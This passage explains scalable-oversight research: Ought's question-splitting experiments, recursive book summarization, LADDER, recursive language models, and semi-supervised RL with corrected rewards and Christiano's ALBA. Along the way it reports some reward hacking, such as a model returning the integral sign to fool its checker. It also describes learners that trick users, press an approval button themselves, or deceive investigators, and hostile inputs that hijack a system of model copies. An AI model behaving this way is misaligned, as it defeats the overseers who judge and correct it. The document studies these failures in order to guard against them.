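Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, comes closer to the original idea. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes language models that use extra computation to find better answers, for instance by reasoning at length, checking an answer or sampling several, and then learn to produce those answers directly. The company repeats these steps so that each version starts from a better model. No person splits the questions. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the company's largest model also received a training signal for the reasoning itself and, by the company's own figures, matched a recent DeepSeek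 model with chains of reasoning 60 per cent shorter.

Deep Cogito says it uses the method in all domains, including those where a computer can't check answers. If so, something else must determine which answers are better, and Deep Cogito doesn't identify it in its announcements. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code or peer-reviewed paper for a later version of the model, so outsiders can't tell whether Cogito's training relies on an external objective.

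## Whether hard reasoning can be split into parts

The 2018 puzzles came with a fixed rule for splitting them, but nobody has such a rule for policy arguments or research questions. Christiano thought this was one of the problems that might defeat the whole approach. In *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 post offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his plan was doomed, he suggested that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person but impossible to split safely.

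### People who each see a small piece

Most of the experiments with people come from Ought, a non-profit research organization that studied how well a group can solve a problem when no member knows the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a tree like the one in HCH, in which each person has fifteen minutes and a computer. If the first person has 100 assistants and each of them has 100 more, the group has 10,101 members. Together they have about 2,500 hours of working time, which is more than a full-time year, but no member has enough time to learn an unfamiliar field of physics.

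Ought tried this with real people instead of copies. In one test, programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a short program. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new. Ought (2018) reported in a progress update that, by the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems. They solved four of the problems in about 47 hours of work.

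This is weak evidence against splitting because fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns, less than 50 minutes of work, and some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. The failures do show a drawback of short turns. In the longest relay, one wrong line of code remained until the last of the 41 players, probably because ten minutes was too little time to find it in a large program. Players found it helpful to spend part of a turn restating the problem for the next person and writing tests for the finished pieces.

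A second system, Mosaic, came closer to amplification because it made participants split questions into a tree and showed them one small workspace at a time. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hard part of the problem.

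### Splitting the judging instead

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants split up a task to having them split up the work of judging an expert's complete answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting any interesting task had required an enormous tree of subtasks. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with checking a finished Sudoku. If a person or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability out of small steps. Finally, a judgement that one answer is better than another can serve directly as a reward in training, whereas an example shows a learner what to do but not how bad each departure from it would be.

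In the experiments, a judge received a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and one was trying to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question got two rival answers, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking anything. Nobody could lie about the review's wording or where a passage appeared, so quotations kept the exchange grounded in the text.

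By October 2019, Ought had not shown that splitting hard reasoning into parts worked reliably. It had expected good ways of splitting questions to emerge as people played, but most of the tactics players found exploited the rules of the game or the habits of music reviewers. The trees of subquestions also grew as large as before. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never reached an answer.

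So the next experiment used arguments of only one to five steps. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, and the main analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true.

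Judges who saw only the claim were right 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 65 per cent with quotations and to 69 per cent with both subclaims and quotations. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. With subclaims, the procedure accepted one of the 25 false claims, but only ten of the 24 true ones.

Even this modest gain is uncertain. Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and two other reasonable choices gave 59 and 55 per cent. The difference between one level of splitting and two was too small to mean much, and some judges at the deeper level had more text to read. The experts also worked for Ought, and had instructions to pick claims that suited a two-level argument. The experiment does show how hard it is to make a step small. Nine false claims got through under one of these settings. In eight of them, judges didn't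 notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight the steps were too complicated.

### Splitting tasks for language models

Ought also trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to copy how people split questions, which is the role of H' in the 2018 paper. For estimates such as the total weight of the world's beards, the model's steps matched the human steps 15 per cent of the time. Another system split questions about films, rivers and schools, looked up each part on Google, and answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

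The largest early test on a realistic task did not require the model to learn how to split the task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. The paper describes the method as a form of iterated amplification with the splitting fixed in advance.

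To train the model at each level, people wrote example summaries, then compared pairs of summaries from the model. A second model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. At the upper levels, a person judging a summary read only the shorter summaries it was based on. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books instead would have cost over 50 times as much for each piece of data.

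The book-summarizing models were tested on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which they had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others from one to seven. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15 per cent scored five. Some human summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and many were more like lists of events than accounts of a story.

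Some of the errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expect trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may become important only two hundred pages later, and with resentment that builds through incidents too minor to include in any chapter summary. Splitting the book better could fix the first kind of error, but it might not help with the resentment, because no single passage contains the evidence.

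In Ought's later work, a developer did the splitting. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used language models to extract facts from scientific papers, such as whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The developer started with a simple split, compared the answers with known correct ones, found the step that had failed and split it further.

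| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the most relevant paragraph | 71% | 25% |
| Put the paper in the prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Developer's final split | 98% | 65% |
| Search for keywords such as "placebo" | 94% | 10% |

The final split used two methods to answer the first question. One followed a careful reader's reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing each, and checking whether any received a placebo. The other applied the same question to every paragraph and combined the answers. Reppert and colleagues examined the records and found that almost all the improvement came from the second method. The keyword search did nearly as well without any reasoning. Splitting clearly helped more with describing the placebo, where the evidence was scattered through the paper, although 20 trials is a small test.

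Most of the gains in these studies came from finding the right passage in a long text. In a related task, about whether patients had stuck to their treatment, the original method wrongly reported 51 times that the paper didn't mention the subject, and each time it had picked the wrong paragraph. Finding the right passage is useful, but it differs from splitting a hard piece of reasoning into parts, and models in 2026 can read far more text at once than the 2022 model in this study.

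Press and colleagues, cited by Reppert and colleagues, report a result that bears more directly on reasoning. When a model could answer every subquestion of a question correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Having the model write and answer its own follow-up questions narrowed this gap. Like X in the example about salt and sugar, the model could answer the parts but often didn't combine them unless made to.

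### Models that choose how to split

Since 2025, several projects have left the splitting entirely to the model. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) does this for integrals. When the model can't solve an integral, it writes easier versions, then easier versions of those, up to three levels down. It practises on all of them by RL. A program checks each answer numerically at five random points and supplies the reward.

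A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 1 or 2 per cent (the paper gives both figures) to 82 per cent on undergraduate problems. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 73 per cent on the qualifying test for a university integration contest. It reached 90 per cent when it also trained on variants of each test problem before answering it.

These are large gains, but the model benefits only from practicing on the easier problems, which are not subquestions. It never uses the answer to an easier integral to work out the harder one, as H would. The method also depends on the checker. Early versions of the model earned rewards by returning the integral sign as the answer, and Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters to stop this.

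The model was also unreliable at making problems easier. About 8 per cent of the variants in the Llama experiments were effectively unsolvable, and many more were harder than the problems they came from. The paper's own example of a path from hard to easy illustrates the difficulty:

1. ∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx
2. ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx
3. ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx
4. ∫ 1/x² dx

The first denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the first integral simplifies to the third. The second is much harder than either. Such mistakes do little harm in LADDER, because an unsolved variant earns no reward and only wastes computation. They would do more harm in amplification, because a bad subquestion can make the final answer wrong. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) makes the general criticism that LADDER and similar methods have no mathematical guarantee that the variants they generate are easier.

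*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) returns to splitting a task into real subquestions. The system stores a long text outside the model, and the model writes short programs that search the text, split it and call further copies of the model on the pieces. This is close to the workspace with external memory that Christiano described in 2016, except that a model does what H would have done. The system can handle texts more than ten times longer than the model could otherwise read.

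On four long-text tasks, GPT-5 used in this way outperformed GPT-5 with other methods at comparable cost. The median improvement was 26 per cent over compaction, in which a model replaces older text with a summary when its context window fills up, and 13 per cent over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On texts short enough for the model to read directly, Zhang and colleagues also report large gains over using it without recursion. An 8-billion-parameter model that they trained to work recursively beat the original version by a median of 28 per cent.

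GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may gain less from the same method. But the recursive system beat another method, CodeAct, by a median of 130 per cent, even though CodeAct also lets the model write programs and call copies of itself. Keeping the text outside the model's prompt may therefore matter as much as splitting the work.

Splitting could help even on short problems, partly because it limits what the model has to read. A model usually reasons in one long chain, with every earlier step still in its context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares this with a recursive model that starts a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer, so that at every step the model reads only the current context. The paper concludes that recursive models can handle problems outside the range they trained on.

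The table shows who or what did the splitting in each study, and where any reward came from.

| Study | Who or what chose the split | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ought, film reviews | Experts on Ought's staff | No training |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed program | People's comparisons |
| Reppert and colleagues | A developer, using known answers | No training by reward |
| Simonds and Yoshiyama | The model | A numerical checker |
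| Zhang and colleagues | The model | None in the GPT-5 tests |

Only the book experiment trained a model on tasks split into parts that no program could grade, and the tasks were split mechanically. Amplification would need a model to choose the split itself, learn from people's judgements of the result, and work on questions whose answers nobody knows. No study in the table combines all three.

### Skill that nobody can put into steps

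People can do many things without being able to explain how. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down thousands of results, many without proof, and nobody could have reproduced his work by asking him for the steps. A commenter on Christiano's prize post raised this problem for creative insight in general. A solution may suddenly occur to someone after hours or years of thought. The brain has presumably built up ways of representing the problem and rules of thumb for searching, but the thinker can't inspect them, so H can't turn them into subquestions.

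Translation raises the same difficulty. Someone who grew up with two languages notices at once when a sentence sounds wrong, often without knowing any rule it breaks. A model trained on millions of translated sentences could acquire this sense, but probably not a group of people who each see one phrase and consult a dictionary.

Christiano agreed that insight and translation were the same case, but said he only wanted amplification to match what RL can do. Copying human expertise, or delegating to a human expert, raised different problems, and he didn't think all of them had clean answers. The commenter replied that a method should at least perform as well as minor variations of itself, including versions that split tasks into larger pieces. This seems right, because if larger pieces preserve more of an expert's skill, developers will be tempted to use them even if small pieces are safer.

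Ought's change of direction in 2019 offers a better reply. A model can use any intuitive skill it learned in training to propose an answer, and people then need to split only the work of judging it. For example, people can test one of Ramanujan's formulas on a few numbers and then look for a proof without knowing how he found it.

But judging can also rest on intuition. In Ought's film experiment, one review never said outright that the film was good. It spent a paragraph describing the heroine's miserable week, including a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, and only the paragraph as a whole left a favourable impression. A judge who saw only short quotations had almost no evidence, and Ought suspected that this was a fundamental limit of small trees. Larger trees would leave room to discuss such a passage, but somebody would still have to read all of it.

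### Whether small pieces add up

Even when every step can be written down, many people with a few minutes each may never match one person who has studied the subject for years. If nobody in the group understands the subject, as in Christiano's relativity textbook example, it is unclear who would ask the right subquestions. The relay players had this problem on a small scale, because a player who needed all ten minutes to read the notes had no time left to improve the program.

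The usual reply is that a group can understand something that no member does, just as a large company can build an aircraft that no employee could design alone. The complexity results support this only where someone already knows how to split the problem. An aircraft company also employs specialists with decades of training, whereas members of the tree start each question with no memory of the last.

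Small human experiments can't settle whether hard reasoning can be split into parts. If interesting tasks need trees of many thousands of people, both supporters and skeptics of splitting would expect ten people working for an hour to fail. Ought looked for ways around this. In some Mosaic experiments, it used "oracles", people with full background information and unlimited time, to answer the subquestions that clearly could be split further, so that the other participants could concentrate on the doubtful ones. In the later game, the honest and dishonest experts agreed to follow just one branch of the tree, so the game tested splitting where it seemed most likely to fail.

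Language models make large trees practical to run, so this objection is easier to test now than it was in 2019. A useful test would take a problem that a model fails even after reasoning at length, and have copies of the model divide it up using the same total computation. The recursive system comes close to this for long texts. Research and policy questions would be a harder test, and someone would have to judge the answers.

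A group can also go wrong when each member does their own job well. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's proposals that he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of a group working to increase YouTube's revenue. One team decides that more views would help. Another team, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, counts each view three times. Nobody intended to cheat, and the second team would have seen the mistake if it had known the purpose, but splitting a task into self-contained parts deliberately leaves that information out. H can include the purpose in each question, but this makes the pieces larger.

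### Flaws that no single step reveals

Judging an argument one step at a time assumes that a bad argument contains a step that looks bad. Ought found cases where this assumption failed. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer had emphasized the film's politics, had described the controversy and was excited that the film was spreading. Each seemed relevant, and together they seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The flaw was a gap between the subclaims, which the opposing expert could not point out because the rules allowed only quotations in reply.

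Longer arguments make the problem worse. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, so a judge who examines any one step will reasonably pass it. Ought's rule accepts an argument if every step passes, so it accepts the false conclusion. An honest expert may know from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails. Researchers who study debate call this an obfuscated argument. The person or model making the argument may not know where the flaw is either, in which case questioning them won't expose it.

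A judge could respond by combining the doubts about every step. If the steps are independent and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 37 per cent, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. This blocks the bad argument, but it also blocks an honest one of the same length and quality. The honest side can sometimes find a shorter argument, make each step more certain or support the conclusion in several independent ways. If it can't, the judge has to leave the question open, and the learner gets no training signal from it.

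A Lean proof with a million steps is as reliable as one with ten, because Lean checks every step. Most steps in an argument about economic policy are only probable, so the conclusion becomes less certain as steps are added.

Someone could also plant a flaw deliberately. Christiano had hoped that showing each copy only a little text would protect it from manipulation, since a few words are less likely to mislead than a long, cunning message. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of the prize money for explaining why this might not protect the whole system. A hostile input could make the copies together carry out whatever computation its author wanted, even if no single copy was misled. Langlois compared this to a known attack on software, in which the attacker strings together harmless fragments of a program's own code to do something harmful. He also credited William Saunders with the point that copies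 which see less may be worse at noticing such an attack, so the security gained for each copy may be lost for the system as a whole.

According to Christiano's award, this kind of protection was likely to be harder than it might seem. The FAQ treats it as unfinished work, along with the broader question of how to make a group more capable without introducing unwanted behaviour.

### Which tasks come apart

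Splitting has worked most clearly on questions whose answer depends on a few facts somewhere in a long text. Each part can be answered from a page or a paragraph, and the answers are easy to combine. Security logs may be partly like this. A model could check every log file for a suspicious login, as Reppert and colleagues checked every paragraph for mention of a placebo. But checking each file separately would probably miss an attack that looks innocent on each machine and suspicious only across all of them.

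Summarizing a book can only partly be split into separate tasks. Summaries of individual passages preserve most of the plot but often lose tone, irony and slow changes. The model also has to choose which details to keep before it has read the later passages that make them important. Wu and colleagues gave the model earlier summaries along with each new passage, which provides context from earlier in the book but not from later. Reading the book twice might help more, because the second reading could start from questions raised by the first.

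There is too little evidence to say whether research and policy questions can be split this way. Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers, as the 2018 puzzles did. The factual parts of a transit comparison resemble the successful cases, but people may disagree about which risks are acceptable as widely as Ought's judges did about a film review. A partial split could still help if it left H with one difficult judgement and reliable facts to base it on.

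Whether splitting saves human work depends mainly on who does the lower levels. In the book experiment, models wrote the lower summaries, and splitting made each human judgement take much less effort. When people did everything, splitting made the work slower and more laborious. Ought's two-level arguments took 1,552 judgements for 49 claims, or about 32 for each claim about a single film review. At that rate, judging 10,000 training episodes would take more than 300,000 human judgements.

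## How semi-supervised reinforcement learning uses a few rewards

Reinforcement learning may need millions of episodes, too many to judge each one with a tree of subquestions. In a May 2016 blog post, Christiano described a setting in which the learner completes many episodes but the overseer works out the true reward for only a few. Those few episodes are labelled, and the rest are unlabelled. He called this semi-supervised reinforcement learning, after semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few examples with answers and many without.

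The aim is still a high true reward on every episode, including unlabelled ones, which nobody judges. An unlabelled episode differs from one with a reward of zero. A chess program that receives a zero for losing learns something about how it played. After an unlabelled episode, the learner receives no number, and the true reward could have been anything.

Labels can be given at random, with the same chance for every episode, or the learner can request them. The second approach is called active learning, and a good algorithm for it needs few requests as well as few episodes.

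The overseer has to keep judging answers throughout training because, as Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback* explains, collecting all the judgements in advance rarely works. A set of labelled photographs can train many image classifiers, because the correct labels are the same for all of them. Judgements of written answers are harder to reuse, because there are so many possible answers that two learners will rarely give the same one, and a single learner starts giving new kinds of answer as it improves. In a conversation, the learner's answers also change what people say next. Users may respond to an odd mistake with a long explanation of it, which no set of ordinary human conversations would contain.

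### What the judgements cost

Suppose it costs one unit to run the learner for an episode and k units to judge the result. If the overseer judges a fraction p of the episodes, the average cost per episode is

1 + pk

An amplified overseer that runs the learner ten times for each judgement has a k of 10, leaving aside the person's time. Training then takes 11 units of compute per episode if the overseer judges every episode, and an average of 2 if it judges a tenth of them. Judging doubles the compute needed for training when p is 1/k. If the overseer uses a thousand times as much compute as the learner, judging just one episode in a thousand doubles the total.

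In 2017, Christiano gave an example of a training overhead he would be happy with. If the overseer costs 1,000 times as much as the learner and judges one episode in 10,000, it adds 10 per cent to the cost of training. He allowed another 10 per cent for the extra training that a learned reward and safeguards against bad behaviour might require.

These sums leave out how many episodes the learner needs, which may rise when labels are scarce. For comparing algorithms, Christiano's 2016 post suggests the score

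N + 1000F

where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of labels, so each label costs as much as 1,000 episodes. The algorithm that reaches a given level of performance at the lowest score is best. The table applies this to a task that an ordinary RL algorithm can learn from 100,000 labelled episodes.

| Method | Episodes | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every episode | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100.1 million |
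| Label one in 1,000 and ignore the rest | 100 million | 100,000 | 200 million |
| Label one in 1,000 and learn equally well from the rest | 100,000 | 100 | 200,000 |

Labelling only some episodes doesn't reduce the number of labels needed by an algorithm that ignores the unlabelled ones. It still needs 100,000 labels, and has to run a thousand times as many episodes to get them. The five-hundredfold reduction in the last row comes entirely from learning from the unlabelled episodes. That row is an ideal, and a real algorithm would fall somewhere between it and the others.

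### Predicting the missing rewards

The most direct of the algorithms that Christiano lists trains a second model, the reward estimator, to fill in the missing rewards:

1. The learner attempts a task. The computer records the attempt and any cheap evidence about how it went.
2. The computer decides at random whether to label the episode. If it does, the overseer works out the true reward.
3. The reward estimator trains on the labelled episodes to predict the true reward from the record.
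4. The learner trains on all the episodes, using the estimator's prediction wherever the true reward is missing.

The estimator and the learner train at the same time. This requires few new components, since many RL algorithms already make learning less noisy by training a network to predict rewards.

For example, an office-cleaning robot might get its true reward from a person who spends an hour inspecting the office. It could get evidence more easily by asking a user whether the room looks clean, or by checking for visible dirt with its own camera. From a few inspections, the estimator might learn that the user's answer predicts the inspector's verdict well. It might later learn that the camera is nearly as good and takes almost no effort to use, so very few inspections could let the robot learn from thousands of camera checks. The estimator also has to learn when each kind of evidence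 fails, as the camera does if the robot has pushed the dirt under a rug.

When X compares two transit designs, the evidence could be the written comparison, the figures it relies on, and whether several copies of X reach the same conclusion. A language model could use this evidence to predict the score the amplified system would give, without working through the subquestions. This estimator is in effect a distilled overseer. It learns to predict the slow system's score in one step, just as X learns to predict that system's answers.

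The estimator can learn from scores or from choices between two answers. *Efficient feedback* doesn't settle which is better, but it describes one advantage of choices. An overseer may want to become stricter as the learner improves, so an answer that earned seven out of ten early in training might deserve only three later. All the old scores would need adjusting, whereas a judgement that one answer is better than another would remain usable. In the Atari and robot experiments where people chose between video clips, Christiano and colleagues trained the systems with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the systems' interactions.

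The estimator can also learn from unlabelled episodes through standard semi-supervised learning methods. If a few episodes in a group of very similar ones are labelled, and all of those earned high rewards, the rest probably did too. Or the estimator can request labels for the events that seem to matter most. In an Atari game, it might request the number of points earned when an enemy ship exploded, then the number earned when a larger ship did.

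Two other approaches use unlabelled episodes to learn about the environment. Suppose a delivery robot has learned from a labelled episode that reaching the loading bay is worth 1. In an unlabelled episode, it finds that the east corridor leads to the bay. Many RL algorithms calculate the value of a place from its immediate reward and the value of wherever it leads, so the robot can now give the corridor a high value too. Alternatively, the robot can use every episode to train a model of the building that predicts where each movement will take it, then plan routes with the model to places it knows to be valuable.

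These two approaches probably help less with written reasoning. The robot has to discover where a corridor leads, but the only immediate effect of writing a word is to make the text one word longer. A model therefore has little to learn about its environment unless it also runs programs or searches for documents. In most reasoning tasks, the unknown is how good the answer is, so success depends almost entirely on how accurately the estimator judges it.

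### Correcting the predictions

If the learner trains on predictions alone, any systematic error in them becomes part of its goal. The labelled episodes can correct this. Let r be the true reward of an episode, r̂ the estimator's prediction and p the chance that the overseer labels the episode. Let L be 1 if the episode is labelled and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

r̂ + (L/p)(r − r̂)

For an unlabelled episode, this is the prediction. For a labelled one, it is the prediction plus 1/p times the prediction's error. Multiplying by 1/p makes each error the overseer finds also account for similar errors in the episodes it didn't label. If the overseer labels one episode in a hundred, each error it finds counts a hundred times.

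The corrected reward is right on average. With probability p it equals r̂ + (r − r̂)/p, and with probability 1 − p it equals r̂, so its average is

p[r̂ + (r − r̂)/p] + (1 − p)r̂ = r

This is true however bad the estimator is. A better estimator makes the reward less noisy, which the variance measures. Only L is random here, and its variance is p(1 − p). Multiplying L by (r − r̂)/p multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so the corrected reward has variance

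(r − r̂)²(1 − p)/p

Suppose an episode deserves a reward of 1 and has a 1 per cent chance of being labelled. If the estimator always predicts 0, which is equivalent to ignoring unlabelled episodes, the learner receives 100 when the episode is labelled and 0 when it isn't. The average is 1 and the variance is 99. If the estimator predicts 0.9, the learner receives 10.9 when the episode is labelled and 0.9 when it isn't. The average is still 1, but the error is a tenth as large, which makes the variance a hundredth as large, at 0.99.

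To reduce the typical error of an average to 0.1, training would need 9,900 such episodes with the useless estimator and 99 with the good one. Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N, and pN is the expected number of labels. The remaining noise therefore depends mostly on the number of labels and the size of the estimator's errors, and extra unlabelled episodes do little to reduce it.

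When the estimator is confidently wrong, the rewards are almost as noisy as they would be with no estimate. Suppose an episode deserves 0 and the estimator predicts 0.9. The learner usually receives 0.9, but it receives −89.1 when the overseer labels the episode. The average is correctly 0, but the variance is about 80. Rewards that large can make training unstable, but capping them would bias the average. If no reward could fall below −10, the average would be 0.79, and most of the estimator's mistake would remain.

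### When the correction fails

The formula works only if every episode has a known, nonzero chance of getting a label. If the overseer never judges answers longer than fifty pages, nothing corrects the estimator's errors about long answers. A wrong value of p makes the correction the wrong size. Suppose the computer selects 1 per cent of episodes, but busy overseers skip half of those. The correction is then half as large as it should be, and an episode that deserves 0 but has a prediction of 0.9 gets an average reward of 0.45. Overseers probably skip the hardest cases most often, and the estimator is likely to make its largest errors on those.

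The estimator must also make its prediction without having trained on that episode's label. A large network can memorize its training examples, so its predictions may be perfect for labelled episodes but poor for the others. The correction would then be zero on every labelled episode, and the errors on unlabelled ones would remain. To avoid this, the computer can save each prediction before the estimator trains on the label. Alternatively, it can split the labelled episodes in two, train a separate estimator on each half, and use each estimator only for the other half.

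Waiting until episodes have finished to choose which ones to label also helps. A learner that knew in advance which episodes the overseer would judge could do the task properly in those and aim for a high predicted reward in the rest.

Even when all this is right, r is only the overseer's judgement, so the overseer's own mistakes remain in the corrected reward.

With requested labels, the chance of a label can differ between episodes, as long as the computer uses the right p for each one. The overseer can then judge more often where the estimator is least reliable. Suppose the estimator's error is 0.1 on 900 episodes and 1 on another 100, and the overseer has time for about ten labels. If every episode has a 1 per cent chance of being labelled, the variances add up to about 10,800. Making the chance proportional to the size of the error gives about 0.5 per cent for the easy episodes and about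 5 per cent for the hard ones, which reduces the total to about 3,500 for the same number of labels.

In practice nobody knows the errors in advance, so the estimator would have to predict where it is likely to be wrong. It will sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. Giving every episode a minimum chance of being labeled means these errors can still be corrected, and it prevents a learner that chooses its own labels from avoiding unfavorable ones.

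### The same correction in language models

Developers who train language models now have the same problem of combining a few expensive human labels with many cheap ones from an AI judge. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that use the human labels to measure the AI judge's errors and subtract them, as the corrected reward does.

They found that this can fail in GRPO, a common RL method for training models to reason. GRPO scores several of the model's answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a developer combines the human and AI scores before these steps, the correction no longer works.

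An example with two answers shows why. The better answer has a true reward of 1 and the worse one 0, but the estimator predicts 0.5 and 0.6, and each answer has a 10 per cent chance of a label. The corrected rewards average 1 and 0, matching the true rewards. But with only two answers, GRPO's last step always turns the higher score into +1 and the lower into −1, however far apart they are. In 81 per cent of cases neither answer has a label, so the worse answer gets +1. In the other 19 per cent, a large correction puts them in the right order, and the better answer gets +1. The better answer therefore gets −0.62 on average, so training makes the model less likely to produce it.

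Frankel and colleagues avoid this by scoring the labelled questions twice, once with the trusted source and once with the AI judge. They apply the last step to each set of scores separately, work out how each set would change the model, and only then combine the changes.

They also prove a limit on every correction of this type that is right on average. With n human-labelled examples, the variance of a training update can't fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variation that the AI's labels don't predict. If the updates from human and AI labels have a correlation of 0.9, S is 19 per cent of the variation, so 100 human labels can be as useful as at most about 530 human labels without the correction, however many AI labels are added.

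To get past the limit, Frankel and colleagues give the correction less than its full weight. The best weight is

B²/(B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the systematic error that the AI's labels introduce. If the AI judge is nearly perfect, the weight is close to zero and training relies on its labels. If the judge is poor, the weight is close to one. When B² equals S/n, the best weight is a half, which also halves the expected squared error compared with the limit. They report that their method, which adjusts the weight during training, outperformed earlier semi-supervised ones on language models with up to 3 billion parameters.

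This is a sensible trade when labels are scarce and the errors are small. But the remaining error doesn't average out over training, and RL tends to find behaviour that this error makes look better than it is. A developer mainly worried about reward gaming might accept more noise to keep the full correction.

### Approval as evidence

Christiano also saw semi-supervised RL as a way to change a learner's goal. His example is a system whose user presses a button whenever the system has done well. If each press is the reward, success means getting the button pressed. A capable learner could then do just as well without doing the task, by tricking the user into pressing the button or by pressing it itself.

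Christiano would prefer the learner to treat a button press as evidence that it did well. In semi-supervised RL, the true reward could come from a slow, careful investigation of a few episodes. The button then gives the estimator one more source of easily collected evidence, like the cleaning robot's camera. Suppose half of all episodes are good, and the user presses the button after 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A press then raises the chance that an episode was good from 50 to 90 per cent. If the learner pressed the button after every episode, a press would leave the chance at 50 per cent. The estimator would learn this from the investigated episodes and stop relying on the button.

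A learner that tampers with the button therefore destroys a useful source of information. The hope is that it will instead keep such evidence reliable, and perhaps explain its actions to the user, because accurate feedback that is easy to collect would help it learn faster.

That hope is less secure than the rest of the argument. Faster learning helps later training, but many RL algorithms reinforce only behaviour that earned reward within the same episode. They would not directly reinforce preserving the button's value for the future. In the short run, pressing the button may still raise the estimator's prediction.

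With the corrected reward, the learner gains nothing on average by pressing the button, even before the estimator has learned to ignore it. If the learner does nothing but press the button, the estimator may predict a reward of 0.9, but occasional rewards of −89.1 bring the average back to 0. Without the correction, the learner would gain 0.9 each time until the estimator learned to ignore the button.

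All of this assumes that the learner can't also fool the investigation. A careful investigation is harder to fool than a button, since the investigator can search the office, check the logs and compare them with what the learner reported. But if the learner understands the task much better than the investigator, it may be able to fool both the button and the investigator. The overseer has to be more capable than the learner it judges, and amplification is supposed to provide such an overseer.

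### How ALBA combines the two methods

Christiano's ALBA proposal of 2016 puts amplification and semi-supervised RL together in a sequence:

1. A person works out the true reward for a small share of the first learner's episodes, and the learner trains by semi-supervised RL. The result is less capable than the person but much faster.
2. Many copies of the trained learner form an amplified system with a shared workspace.
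3. This amplified system becomes the overseer for a second learner. It judges only a small share of the episodes, and the second learner also trains by semi-supervised RL.
4. Copies of the second learner form the overseer for a third, and the process continues.

Each learner gets its rewards from an overseer, which is an amplified version of the previous learner. Because the overseer is more capable than a single copy of the previous learner, the new learner can become more capable too. It can learn only what the overseer can recognize as good and what the RL algorithm can learn.

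The larger the share of episodes the overseer judges, the less thinking can go into each judgement. ALBA's example budget of a billion operations per judgement would be far too large if every operation required a run of the learner, because just 100 judgements would need 100 billion runs. At 1,000 runs per judgement, the same 100 judgements would need only 100,000 runs, a small addition to a training process with millions of episodes.

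Training a separate learner in every round also takes more time. Ten learners with equal training times would take ten times as long as one. Christiano suggested that earlier learners might need much less training because they are less capable. If each took 20 per cent as long as the next, even a very long sequence would take only 25 per cent longer than the last learner alone.

Another option is to use a single learner throughout and have copies of it help judge its episodes. Christiano thought this more practical but saw a new danger that the learner could manipulate the reward, and that the manipulated reward could then favour further manipulation. To prevent this, the person could sometimes judge without the learner's help, or consult an older version of it.

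In a later comment on iterated amplification, Christiano wrote that he usually imagines using semi-supervised RL for distillation. The 2018 puzzle experiments trained X by imitation and did not test a reward estimator or an overseer that judges only a few episodes.

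## Experiments with few rewards

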